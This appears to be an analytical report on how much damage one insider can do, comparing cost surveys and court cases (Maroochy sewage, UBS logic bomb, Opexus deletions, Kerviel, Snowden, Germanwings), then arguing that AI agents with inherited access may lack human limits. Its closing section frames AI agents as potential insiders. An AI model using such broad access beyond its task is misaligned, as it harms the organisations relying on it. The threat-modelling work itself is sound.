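The cost figures include spending on some of the products that sponsors sell. Technology, including software licences and the declining value of equipment, makes up 30% of the average cost in the DTEX study. Buying more monitoring software after an incident could therefore make the incident appear more expensive.

The recommendations also tend to match the sponsor's products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* reports that DTEX advised security officers to invest in behavioural intelligence, which it sells. In the Trellix survey, Trellix's security chief recommended using AI agents to respond to threats at machine speed. Either recommendation might be good advice, but neither survey tested it.

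ACFE also has an interest, since it trains and certifies fraud investigators. But its survey is more useful for estimating damage, because it publishes its selection rules and reports medians and quartiles as well as averages. It shows that the typical fraud costs $104,000, although the average is $1.5 million. Without a median, an average of $742,125 per malicious incident could come from hundreds of similar losses or from a few very large losses among many small ones.

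### Twelve months, 67 days and 15 hours

Three estimates of how long an insider incident lasts range from about 15 hours to 12 months. The typical fraud in ACFE's data lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Organisations in the DTEX study took an average of 67 days to contain an incident. The security officers in the Trellix survey said they needed about seven hours to detect an incident and another eight to respond.

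Any estimate of damage depends heavily on which of these durations is used. At ACFE's figure of $6,300 a month for employees, a thief would take about $130 in 15 hours, $14,000 in 67 days and $76,000 in 12 months.

ACFE measures the time from the start of the fraud to its discovery, which comes closest to the window (T) in the damage formula. This time could still be shorter than the window, because the thief may keep their access while the employer investigates. It could also be longer than for most insider incidents, because ACFE covers only fraud and only each investigator's largest case. The fraudsters tried to hide what they did in all but 11% of the cases.

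The 67 days seem to measure mainly what happens after discovery. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* describes them as the time organisations spend containing an incident, the most expensive stage of the response at an average of $247,587. An insider might have stolen data for a year before those 67 days began, and containment can continue long after the insider has lost access, for example while staff track down copies of a file.

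The 67-day figure is also an average, so a few very long incidents could raise it. Organisations contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) describes 67 days as a record low, down from 86 in 2023. The figure for 2024 was 81 days, as in CISA's guide. However, quick containment was no more common in the latest study than in Ponemon (2020), which also found that organisations contained 13% of incidents within 30 days, when the average was 77 days.

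The 15-hour figure is an estimate by security officers, who can't account for incidents they don't know about, such as an undiscovered fraud in the accounts department. In the same survey, 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees used AI tools, so they have probably missed some incidents involving those tools.

Most of the incidents that companies know about may be minor. Suppose a company discovers 99 misdirected emails after an hour each and one payroll fraud after a year. The median time to detection is one hour, and the average is about 89 hours, or less than four days. The company could not tell from either figure that its most expensive incident had lasted a year.

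ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that organisations in IBM's 2026 study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a data breach. The average includes the time before discovery, which may be why it is so much longer than 67 days, but it also covers attacks by outsiders.

Even 15 hours would be too slow to stop the script in the earlier example, which copied every customer record in two hours. For slower crimes, such as payroll fraud, a company could estimate its own window by measuring the time between the start of each past incident and the insider's loss of access. It should examine the longest incidents separately, since the most expensive cases account for most of the losses.

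## Cases in which access, skill or time limited the damage

Unlike surveys of losses, court records can show what stopped a particular insider. Vitek Boden, Roger Duronio and the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter all damaged computer systems after leaving an employer, but at very different speeds. Boden sent commands by hand for about two months. Duronio wrote a program that damaged more than 1,000 computers at the same time. Prosecutors say that Muneeb Akhter deleted a database every 35 seconds, on average, for almost an hour.

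### Sewage released by radio

Maroochy Shire, a council area on the coast of Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations. The contractor Hunter Watertech fitted each one with a small computer that started and stopped the pumps, reported faults and took instructions from a control centre by radio. Boden supervised the contractor's work there for about two years and resigned in December 1999. He then asked the council for a job, but it turned him down.

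The rejection is the likely motive, although Boden denied the attacks. It fits CERT's model, in which sabotage starts with an unmet expectation.

Boden never worked for the council, and his authorised access ended when he left the contractor. But he knew which radio frequencies the stations used and how each one identified itself. He also had one of the contractor's pump computers and a copy of the software for changing the pumps' settings. The network accepted commands from any device that sent a valid station number, so he could pose as a pumping station with a laptop and a two-way radio. He could do this without an account, so the council could not have stopped him by closing one.

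The intrusions began in February 2000. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the control centre, and the centre lost contact with some stations. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss (2008) count at least 46 times that Boden sent commands to the equipment. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, waterways and a hotel's grounds, killing marine life.

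The system was new, so the failures at first looked like ordinary faults. The Queensland Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Boden* (2002) describes how an engineer from Hunter Watertech recorded the radio traffic and concluded that a person was causing them. On 16 March the engineer exchanged messages with a false station using the number 14. When he blocked it, the intruder switched to another number.

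Between about 7:30 and 9 p.m. on 23 April, someone using the identity of station 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. Police already suspected Boden and stopped his car that night. They found a laptop with the contractor's software, a radio and a pump computer set to identify itself as station 4. A jury convicted him in 2001. On appeal he argued that faults in the system or mistakes by council staff could explain some of the messages, but the court left his two-year prison sentence in place.

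Any of the 142 stations might have accepted Boden's commands, but he was slowed by having to send them himself. He disabled the alarms at four stations in 90 minutes, or about one every 22 minutes. At that pace he would have needed roughly 53 hours to disable the alarms at all 142. A program that sent the same commands to every station in turn might have done it in one night. The council's staff could then have faced dozens of overflowing stations at once, with no alarms to show where to go first.

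Working by hand also shortened the time Boden had to act. Each intrusion gave the engineer more traffic to study, and Boden had to keep his equipment with him. If he had stopped after the first spill, the council might have continued to blame the new system. Time was therefore the main limit on the damage, and his repeated attacks did more to impose that limit than any control the council already had in place.

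It is harder to estimate how much more sewage he would have released in another two months, because the damage did not build up at a steady rate. Many of the intrusions only stopped pumps or silenced alarms, so he could have caused another large spill the next night or not at all.

### A logic bomb at a brokerage

Duronio was a system administrator in the Weehawken, New Jersey, offices of UBS PaineWebber, a US brokerage firm. He was authorized to install programs on computers in branch offices across the country. He had complained repeatedly about his pay and was angry that his annual bonus was smaller than he expected. He resigned on 22 February 2002.

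Federal prosecutors in New Jersey said that Duronio had built a logic bomb during his last months at the firm and placed it on about 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 networked computers in its branches. It began deleting files at 9:30 a.m. on Monday 4 March, as the stock market opened. CERT and the Secret Service reported a higher figure of over 1,300 affected servers, and 10 billion deleted files.

Duronio also had a financial motive. He had spent more than $20,000 on put options on shares of UBS, the firm's parent company. Put options gain value when a share price falls, and he apparently expected news of the attack to push the price down. It didn't fall enough for him to profit.

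Which act counts as the first harmful one in this case depends on how harm is defined. Duronio broke the firm's trust when he planted the program, but nobody lost a file until ten days after he resigned. The firm could have prevented the whole loss by finding the program before 4 March. Closing his account on the day he left made no difference, because the program could run without him.

The firm noticed the attack as soon as its branches lost their systems, but by then it was too late to prevent much of the damage. An administrator attacking 1,000 servers by hand, at five minutes each, would have needed about 83 hours, or two working weeks. A colleague who noticed the first few failures could have saved nearly all the rest. Duronio's program ran on all the servers at the same time, so the speed of the attack depended on how many computers held a copy, not on how fast he could type.

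Skill mattered more in this case than in most of the sabotage in CERT's files, where ordinary commands were usually enough. Duronio had to write code that would wait for a date, run without him and spread across many machines. But he also needed an administrator's access to install it on them. A branch employee who wrote the same program could probably have damaged only the computers their own account controlled.

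Investigators found parts of the code on Duronio's home computers and a printed copy in his bedroom. In 2006 a jury convicted him of computer sabotage and securities fraud. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to repay about $3.1 million, roughly what the firm had spent assessing and repairing the damage. That sum excludes the business the brokers lost. Witnesses testified that some branches went without their normal systems for days or weeks.

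Technicians were able to restore many of the servers from backup tapes, which kept the loss from being far larger. The manufacturer in CERT's files that lost $10 million to a logic bomb could not do this, because the administrator had first obtained the only backup tapes. The two firms were too different to compare directly, but if Duronio had also controlled the tapes, he could have turned weeks of disruption into a permanent loss of many branches' records.

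### Two brothers and one open account

Opexus, the Washington contractor that fired the Akhter brothers but left Muneeb's account open, supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies. The brothers were engineers there and worked on one system for managing investigations and another for handling Freedom of Information Act requests for government records. Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that both had engineering degrees and had served prison sentences for hacking. Sohaib told Bloomberg News that he took the job on the understanding that his security clearances would come through, and that they never did.

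The harm began before Opexus dismissed Muneeb and Sohaib. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. Sohaib found the password with a database query, and it was later used to open that person's email account. This account comes from the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, which is based on court records and trial evidence.

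Opexus then learned of Sohaib's criminal record and fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), a revised list of charges, gives the most detailed account of the next few hours. The times below are prosecutors' allegations.

| Time on 18 February 2025 | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | Opexus fires the brothers and disables Sohaib's remote connection and Windows account |
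| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database, then orders its deletion |
| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear the logs on database servers after deleting databases |
| 5:14 p.m. | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb says he will clean up |
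| 5:44 p.m. | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear the logs on a Windows server |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies about 1,805 EEOC files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

The brothers' case comes close to a natural experiment on access. They had the same employer, similar training and the same grievance, and they were together at the time. Opexus had closed Sohaib's account, so he couldn't get in, but Muneeb's account still worked and he could delete databases within a minute of connecting. The comparison isn't perfect, because Sohaib had less reason to look for another way in while his brother was already connected.

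Bloomberg News reported that Opexus's own investigation found the brothers had kept administrative access while the company processed their departure. The same evening, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that everyone reached the databases with one shared username and password. If that is true, closing a personal database account would have achieved little, and the company would also have had to block the brothers' connection to the network.

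The AI tool probably played a small part. Prosecutors say the brothers used it when they did not know the database commands they needed, but both questions in the indictment are about erasing logs. Muneeb asked the first three minutes after he began deleting databases. The tool may therefore have helped the brothers hide the deletions more than carry them out.

The brothers' attempt to hide their actions did not work for long. According to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026), they had left a recording of their video call running, which would explain how prosecutors could quote what they said to each other at 5:14 p.m. Someone wiped both work laptops three days later by reinstalling the operating systems, but the deleted databases were on the company's servers, where the damage was obvious.

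Sources disagree about how many databases were deleted. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the attack, counted 34, including one from the General Services Administration, in a report that Bloomberg News saw in 2025. Prosecutors have said about 96 since the first indictment that November. Their figure is probably better because they had several more months to investigate, but neither source explains the difference. The deletions took 56 minutes according to the indictment, but "several hours" according to the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict.

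The indictment gives no reason why Muneeb stopped at 5:52 p.m., so it is also unclear whether access or time ended the deletions. He may have run out of databases that he could reach, in which case access was the limit and another hour would have made no difference. If Opexus cut him off, time was the limit, and he would have deleted one or two more databases with each extra minute. Assuming he deleted them at a steady pace, stopping him after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about 17 databases instead of 96.

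Muneeb's reach was limited because some agencies that used Opexus's software kept their data on their own servers, while others stored it with the company. If Opexus had held every customer's data in one place and his account had covered all of it, he could have destroyed much more in the same evening.

### What the courts have decided

On 15 April 2026 both brothers signed plea agreements and statements of facts. That day the judge accepted Muneeb's guilty plea to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He later wrote to the court from prison to try to withdraw the plea, Sims reports, but the department's page still listed it in July.

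Sohaib changed his mind during the same hearing. When the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he answered no. He then dismissed his lawyer and argued that prosecutors should not be able to use the statement he had signed. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected that argument on 1 May in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The judge found that Sohaib had signed voluntarily and had broken the agreement by withdrawing, so the jury could see the statement with every mention of a plea removed.

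On 7 May the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and possessing firearms as a convicted felon. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court set his sentencing for 9 September, and the department's case page lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without naming the brother. No report of a sentence for either brother had appeared by early October.

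The verdict and the plea establish that both men committed crimes, but not that every time listed in the indictment is correct. Both had denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg News interviewed them in 2025.

Some of the charges concern harm that continued long after the evening of the deletions. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb had copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and tried them on other websites, since many people reuse passwords. He allegedly got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times and was still using a victim's airline miles in December 2025, the month of his arrest. Closing his account during the meeting would not have stopped him from using the stolen passwords, because he no longer needed the company's network to do so.

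### How recovery limits lasting damage

The formula for the most damage an insider can do counts everything they destroy, including things that the organisation later gets back. The lasting loss is usually smaller:

Lasting loss = damage − value restored + cost of recovery

Suppose an insider deletes a database worth $1 million. The company spends $50,000 restoring a four-day-old backup, which recovers everything except $10,000 worth of recent records. The total loss is $60,000, or 6% of the database's value. If the only backup is a year old and restores half the value at the same cost, the loss is $550,000.

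The age of the last good copy matters. In March 2025, several US agencies told people who had asked for government records that requests filed over four days from 14 February had been lost. This would make sense if Opexus had restored copies from about 14 February, four days before the deletions, but Bloomberg News does not say how the company recovered its data. The attack also disabled two of Opexus's main systems. The disruption affected requests submitted over a month at the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances exports.

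Backups work only if the insider can't reach them. A backup made after someone planted a logic bomb will also contain the bomb. Technicians who restore that copy without removing the bomb could lose the same files again when it next runs. The company may have to choose between a recent copy that needs cleaning and an older one that lacks weeks of work.

Much less can be restored after other kinds of harm. Maroochy Shire could restart its pumps and clean up the spill, but it couldn't bring back the marine life that had died. Victims of information theft can limit later misuse by changing a stolen password once they know about the theft, but they can't change their tax history.

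Recovery also takes time, and an organisation can suffer serious harm while it waits. A brokerage without its systems for a week loses trades that backups cannot restore. In a hospital, an hour without patients' records could be dangerous even if technicians later restored them all.

| | Boden | Duronio | Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (V) | Up to 142 pumping stations, through knowledge and equipment kept after he left | More than 1,000 servers in branch offices | Databases that Opexus hosted, but not those on agencies' own servers |
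| Rate (r) | Commands sent by hand; on one evening, a station about every 22 minutes | All the affected servers at once | Allegedly a database about every 35 seconds |
| Window (T) | About two months, until police stopped his car | Ten days from resignation to the attack, then too fast for anyone to intervene | Allegedly 56 minutes for the deletions; about ten months for misuse of passwords |
| Recovery | Pumps restarted and sewage cleaned up; marine life lost | Many servers restored from backups, for about $3.1 million | Systems restored, some data lost for good; stolen information could not be recalled |
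| Main limit on the damage | Time, because he worked by hand and repeated attacks exposed him | Access to the branch servers, then backups | Access for Sohaib; access or time for Muneeb |

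## Cases in which one insider did extreme damage

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Andreas Lubitz, an airline co-pilot, deliberately crashed a passenger plane, killing himself and 149 other people. None of them held a senior post, yet each did far more damage than most insiders in the surveys and criminal case files, so their cases are the hardest test of the idea that access, skill and time limit what one person can do.

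### A €49 billion bet at a French bank

Kerviel worked on a desk of eight people who traded products linked to share prices. The whole desk was allowed to take €125 million of market risk. Kerviel was supposed to match most of his purchases with sales, so that gains and losses would roughly cancel out. Société Générale's inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), describes how he instead made large bets on whether the market would rise or fall.

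He placed his largest bets with index futures, contracts to buy or sell a share index at a fixed price on a later date. The bank puts down only a small deposit but has to cover the whole loss, as in the earlier example of a trader using borrowed money.

Suppose a trader buys index futures worth €1 billion. If the index falls by 10%, the bank loses €100 million. The trader then records a fake sale of the same size. The bank's computer subtracts one from the other and shows a position of zero, so the manager sees no risk and no profit or loss, even though the bank still holds the futures at the exchange.

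The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades of this kind. Closing his bets left Kerviel with real profits, which he hid with another 115 fictitious trades at false prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the company SolarWorld at €63 and selling them at €53, an invented loss of €22.7 million. He also used at least nine false accounting adjustments, one of them for almost €1.5 billion.

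Kerviel had worked in the office that records and checks trades before he became a trader, and he timed his false entries around the bank's checks. The bank confirmed trades with a later start date only a few days before that date. It compared its trades with those of its subsidiary ClickOptions only once a month, and checked accounting adjustments only at the end of the month. Kerviel cancelled each false entry before the check and replaced it with a new one. He also varied the entries so that he seldom had to explain himself to the same person twice, and he forged seven emails. The inspectors found no sign that he had used a colleague's login without that person's knowledge.

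The hidden positions grew as follows:

| Date | Approximate hidden position | Compared with the desk's limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | €10 million, in shares | 0.08 times |
| August 2006 | €140 million, in shares | 1.1 times |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion, in index futures | 21 times |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion | 45 times |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion | 224 times |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion | 240 times |
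| 31 December 2007 | None in index futures | – |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion | 392 times |

In its early stages, Kerviel's unauthorized trading grew fastest while nobody was directly supervising him. His manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't appoint a replacement until April. In March, Kerviel approved the monthly results of his own main account.

The fraud lasted two and a half years, but the loss came from its last three weeks. At the end of 2007, Kerviel's hidden bets had made a profit of about €1.5 billion, so the bank would have come out ahead if it had caught him then. He then built the €49 billion position in 13 trading days. The bank discovered it on 20 January and sold it over the next three days as share prices fell. The bank lost €6.4 billion on the position, about 13% of its value, or €4.9 billion overall after the earlier profit.

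This is very different from payroll fraud, in which the loss grows by a similar amount each month. Unusually, the employer's loss was also far out of proportion to the insider's gain. The inspectors found no evidence that Kerviel had taken any money. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, he received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, then asked for €600,000 for 2007 and received €300,000. The bank lost about 16,000 times his 2007 bonus.

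### The alerts that the bank missed

Kerviel's trades set off 93 internal alerts that staff failed to follow up properly, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. Staff mostly followed their procedures, but the procedures did not require them to check whether his explanations were true. Nobody monitored cancelled trades or the size of positions before the computer subtracted offsetting trades, and either check could have exposed him.

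A single phone call in response to the last alerts could have saved the bank a great deal of money. In early January 2008, Kerviel changed eight fictitious trades to make them appear to be with an outside broker instead of ClickOptions. The risk system then calculated what the bank would lose if the broker failed, and on 7 January the figure was so large that staff suspected an error. One of them asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted not understanding his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the alert disappeared.

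The same trades turned up again on 15 January, when accountants calculated how much capital the bank needed. Kerviel now claimed that the trades were with a different bank and forged an email to support the claim. A manager suggested phoning that bank on Saturday 19 January, and the call revealed that the trades did not exist. If Kerviel had built his position at a steady pace, it would have stood at about €19 billion on the evening of 8 January, and a call that day could have prevented about 60% of the final bet.

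Kerviel may have had help. The bank's interim report in February 2008 found no evidence of an accomplice. By May, the inspectors had found that an assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and had emailed Kerviel a figure very close to his hidden profit. The assistant worked for a separate department and was supposed to check Kerviel's trades. The inspectors couldn't question him during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts, where Kerviel was the only defendant.

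Mediapart reports that Kerviel admitted the fictitious trades but insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. The inspectors concluded that managers had tolerated smaller bets within a single day but did not know about the huge ones. The bank had an interest in that conclusion, since it was investigating itself. But even its own account shows that managers ignored warnings, including two letters from the futures exchange Eurex. In one question, Eurex mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours, almost ten times the desk's limit.

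The French courts also had to decide how much of the loss was Kerviel's fault. In 2010 a Paris court sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay €4,915,610,154 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2012). On 19 March 2014, France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction (Cour de cassation, 2014) but threw out the damages because the lower court had ignored the bank's own faults (Le Club des juristes, 2016).

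A court in Versailles then held Kerviel only partly responsible for the loss (Cour de cassation, 2021). It ordered him to pay €1 million (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2018), about 0.02% of the loss. Kerviel had decided to place the bets, but he could lose so much only because the bank backed them all. His trades were thought to exceed the bank's market value, according to Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*.

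After the fraud, Société Générale tightened access to its computers and began checking cancelled trades and the full size of positions. These measures address the trick Kerviel used, but they work only if the bank has enough people to investigate what the checks find. A review by the accounting firm PwC found that the bank's control staff had not kept up with the growth in trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

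### Snowden and the copied files

Edward Snowden worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, first Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong with copies of classified files, which he gave to journalists. The first articles appeared in June, and US prosecutors charged him that month with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since then, so no court has tried him or established what he took.

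At Dell, Snowden was a system administrator. Administrators move files between servers, repair accounts and make backups, so they can often open documents that they don't need to read. The NSA had also put a lot of material on internal websites that thousands of people with the right clearance could see, partly because US agencies had tried to share more information after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Snowden therefore didn't need to hack anything to get much of what he copied.

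Edward Snowden may have needed a colleague's password to get some of the NSA material he took. In a 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said that a civilian colleague had typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

Intelligence officials told the New York Times in 2014 that Snowden had used a web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. His memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), describes a system called Heartbeat, which he built to collect documents from different agencies' internal sites into one feed for his colleagues. Heartbeat also gave him a copy of all those documents in one place. He then moved files onto tiny memory cards and carried them out of the building.

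The House of Representatives' intelligence committee investigated Snowden's leak and published a short summary in September 2016. The committee said that he copied 1.5 million files and that the large-scale copying began in the summer of 2012. Someone who saved one document a minute by hand, eight hours a day, could copy about 100,000 in the ten months before Snowden left. At that pace, 1.5 million would take about 12 years. If the committee's figure is right, automation raised the rate at least fifteenfold.

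But the figure is disputed. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time, estimated in 2013 that Snowden had given journalists between 50,000 and 200,000 documents. Part of the difference comes from what each number counts, since a program may open or collect far more files than a person carries away, and the person may hand over only some of those. Logs can show which files a program accessed on a server, but they may not show which were copied to a memory card. Snowden says that he gave all his files to journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Russia. Journalists have published only a small part of the collection.

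The harm is even harder to measure, because most of the evidence for it is secret and outsiders can't check how much of it happened and how much the agencies only feared. The committee said that Snowden had done tremendous damage to national security, and that most of the files had nothing to do with Americans' privacy but concerned military and intelligence programmes of great interest to foreign rivals. The content of those files is a serious objection to copying in bulk, since even a well-meaning person can't read hundreds of thousands of documents before deciding to take them. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, accused the committee of factual errors about Snowden's life.

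Snowden's defenders argue that he revealed unlawful surveillance. The first article based on his leaks described a secret court order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over records of its customers' calls. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this bulk collection, and Congress ended it the same year. Another appeals court found it unlawful in 2020. An independent government board reported in 2014 that it knew of no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference.

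Snowden's critics and defenders could both be right, because they are largely talking about different documents. The Verizon order was only a few pages long and started a debate that changed the law, but that doesn't show that the public needed the rest of what he copied. His defenders reply that officials had denied the programmes' existence or scale, so one document might not have been enough, and that journalists chose what to publish.

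Afterwards, the NSA required two people for some tasks that administrators had done alone, such as moving data onto portable devices. Alexander also announced in August 2013 that the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had only partly implemented its new safeguards.

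### Ten minutes in a locked cockpit

Germanwings Flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015 with 144 passengers and six crew. Lubitz, the co-pilot, was flying the plane, an Airbus A320, and the captain was handling the radio. The times below are in UTC, an hour behind local time, and come from the cockpit recordings and flight data in the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident authority.

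| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 9:30:53 | Lubitz changes the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet |
| 9:33:47 | An air traffic controller asks about the plane's altitude and gets no answer |
| 9:34:31 | Someone outside the cockpit asks to come in |
| 9:35:32 | Knocking on the door begins |
| 9:39:30 | Violent blows on the door begin |
| 9:40:41 | An automatic voice warns that the ground is close |
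| 9:41:06 | The plane hits a mountainside in the French Alps |

Lubitz acted 29 seconds after the cockpit door opened for the captain to leave, and the plane crashed 10 minutes and 13 seconds later. His instructors had rated him above standard, but he needed little skill to do it because the autopilot flew the whole descent and he only had to choose the altitude and speed.

The locked cockpit door gave the co-pilot enough time to crash the plane. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that would withstand gunfire and attempts to break in. Crew could enter an emergency code from outside in case both pilots were unconscious, but a pilot inside could refuse the request and keep the door locked. The designers assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. When someone first asked to come in, the plane was still above 25,000 feet and more than six minutes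 from crashing. If the door had opened then, the captain would probably have had time to stop the descent.

People outside the plane could do even less. Controllers called the flight repeatedly but had no way to take control of it. A French fighter jet took off at 9:48, seven minutes after the crash.

On the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, Lubitz had set the target altitude to 100 feet several times. BEA considers this a possible rehearsal. The plane was already descending on a controller's instructions, so its path looked normal. It transmitted the setting, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

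Lubitz's doctors knew more about his illness than his airline did. He had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and he became ill again in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Lubitz withheld some of his sick notes from Germanwings and kept flying. None of the pilots who flew with him reported any concern. His doctors did not alert any authority. Under German law, a doctor who breached medical confidentiality could be jailed for up to a year.

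### The two-person cockpit rule

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the lavatory, a flight attendant would usually take their place. The attendant could open the door and might make a suicidal pilot less likely to act. Airlines in many other countries already did this, and EASA knew of no incident that the practice had caused.

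Earlier cases show that having a second person in the cockpit sometimes helps. In 2012, a JetBlue captain in the United States began talking incoherently during a flight. When he left the cockpit, his co-pilot kept him out and brought in an off-duty captain, and the plane landed safely. In 1994, however, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed his plane, killing all 44 people on board. His co-pilot was beside him but couldn't stop him. In 1982, a mentally ill Japan Airlines captain crashed just short of a runway, killing 24 people, although his co-pilot was pulling back on the controls.

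If a trained pilot at the controls could not prevent these crashes, a flight attendant would have had even less chance. But both captains acted close to the ground or by forcing the controls. Lubitz set a long descent from 38,000 feet, which would have given a second person several minutes to open the door. The rule therefore seems most useful against crashes like Lubitz's, which prompted it.

The rule also creates a risk, because it brings another person into the cockpit who might be dangerous too. The German pilots' union thought that the risks outweighed any improvement in security, according to The Express Tribune (2016). A German government task force disagreed and concluded that the rule increased safety. BEA saw possible benefits but warned that the rule could not fully remove the risk of suicide. It did not recommend redesigning the doors, because it considered an attack from the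 cabin the greater threat.

EASA relaxed its advice in 2016 and let each airline decide, after assessing its own risks, whether to keep two people in the cockpit. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They may have been right that the extra door openings and people created new risks, but deliberate crashes are so rare that no airline could have measured the rule's effect in two years.

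BEA put more weight on medical care. Aviation doctors generally accept a risk of up to 1% a year that illness will suddenly disable a pilot, because another pilot can take over. BEA argued that this reasoning fails when the ill pilot is trying to crash, and suggested a target of 0.01%. It also doubted that screening every pilot in depth would help, because sudden psychosis is rare and hard to predict, and a pilot can hide it. BEA recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, clearer rules on when doctors should report a patient, and financial protection for pilots who lose their licence. Lubitz had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing his future income.

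### Leverage, copying and sole control

The three men were able to do extreme damage for different reasons. Kerviel traded with leverage, so a small deposit let him win or lose money on a much larger sum. Snowden could copy information, which takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place. Lubitz had sole control of an airliner, so he could kill everyone on board.

Time affected the damage differently in each case. The bank would have lost far less if it had stopped Kerviel a week earlier, and catching him on 31 December would have been better still. Stopping Snowden's program after a month would have reduced the number of files but might not have kept the Verizon order secret. Stopping Lubitz in the first several minutes would probably have saved everyone, but a response after eleven minutes was too late.

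Stricter limits on access would also have reduced the damage. If the bank's computers had refused any real trade that took the desk above €125 million, the same 13% fall would have cost about €16 million, less than 1% of the actual loss, even if Kerviel had lied just as skilfully. The NSA could have let its administrators move files without being able to read them, for example by encrypting the files and giving the keys to other staff. That would have slowed the administrators' work but protected secrets even from someone with plenty of time.

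An airline can't limit a pilot's access in the same way, because a pilot must be able to change the plane's altitude to avoid a storm or land in an emergency. The airline can only divide that control between two people, and the Royal Air Maroc crash shows that even this can fail. The remaining protection is to choose pilots carefully and make it safe for them to admit that they are ill.

The damage an insider can do is limited by the power the organisation gives them in practice, whatever its written limits are. In these cases, the insider's rank and skill did little to set that limit. Kerviel could not lose more than the bank could pay, Snowden could not copy files he had no way to reach, and Lubitz could kill only the people on the plane and anyone beneath it. These limits were very high because the organisations had given one person so much power, sometimes without realising it. Société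 Générale thought it had trusted a whole desk with €125 million, but its systems let one junior trader commit €49 billion.

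## Why the limits on one person may not hold for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and payment system and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices. The agent is now an insider, just as a payroll clerk is. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer similarly say in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, that their definition of an insider works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

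Employers impose some of the limits on human insiders, such as a cap on payments, but others come from being human. Boden had to send each command himself, and most people need sleep, know only one or two trades and depend on colleagues who might refuse to help. An AI agent may have none of these human limits.

### Reach, rate, window and skill

| | One employee | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (V) | The access the job needs, plus whatever the employee can obtain | Often all the access of the person who set the agent up |
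| Rate (r) | Typing speed, unless the employee has a script | Software speed, multiplied by the number of agents |
| Window (T) | Works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week | Can work all 168 |
| Skill | Usually one or two specialisms | Many specialisms in one system |

AI agents often get access that has little to do with their task. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes data from customers of Nudge Security, which sells software for overseeing agents. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often work through the account of the employee who created them. If a sales manager builds an agent to write a weekly summary and it uses the manager's account, it can open every customer record the manager can.

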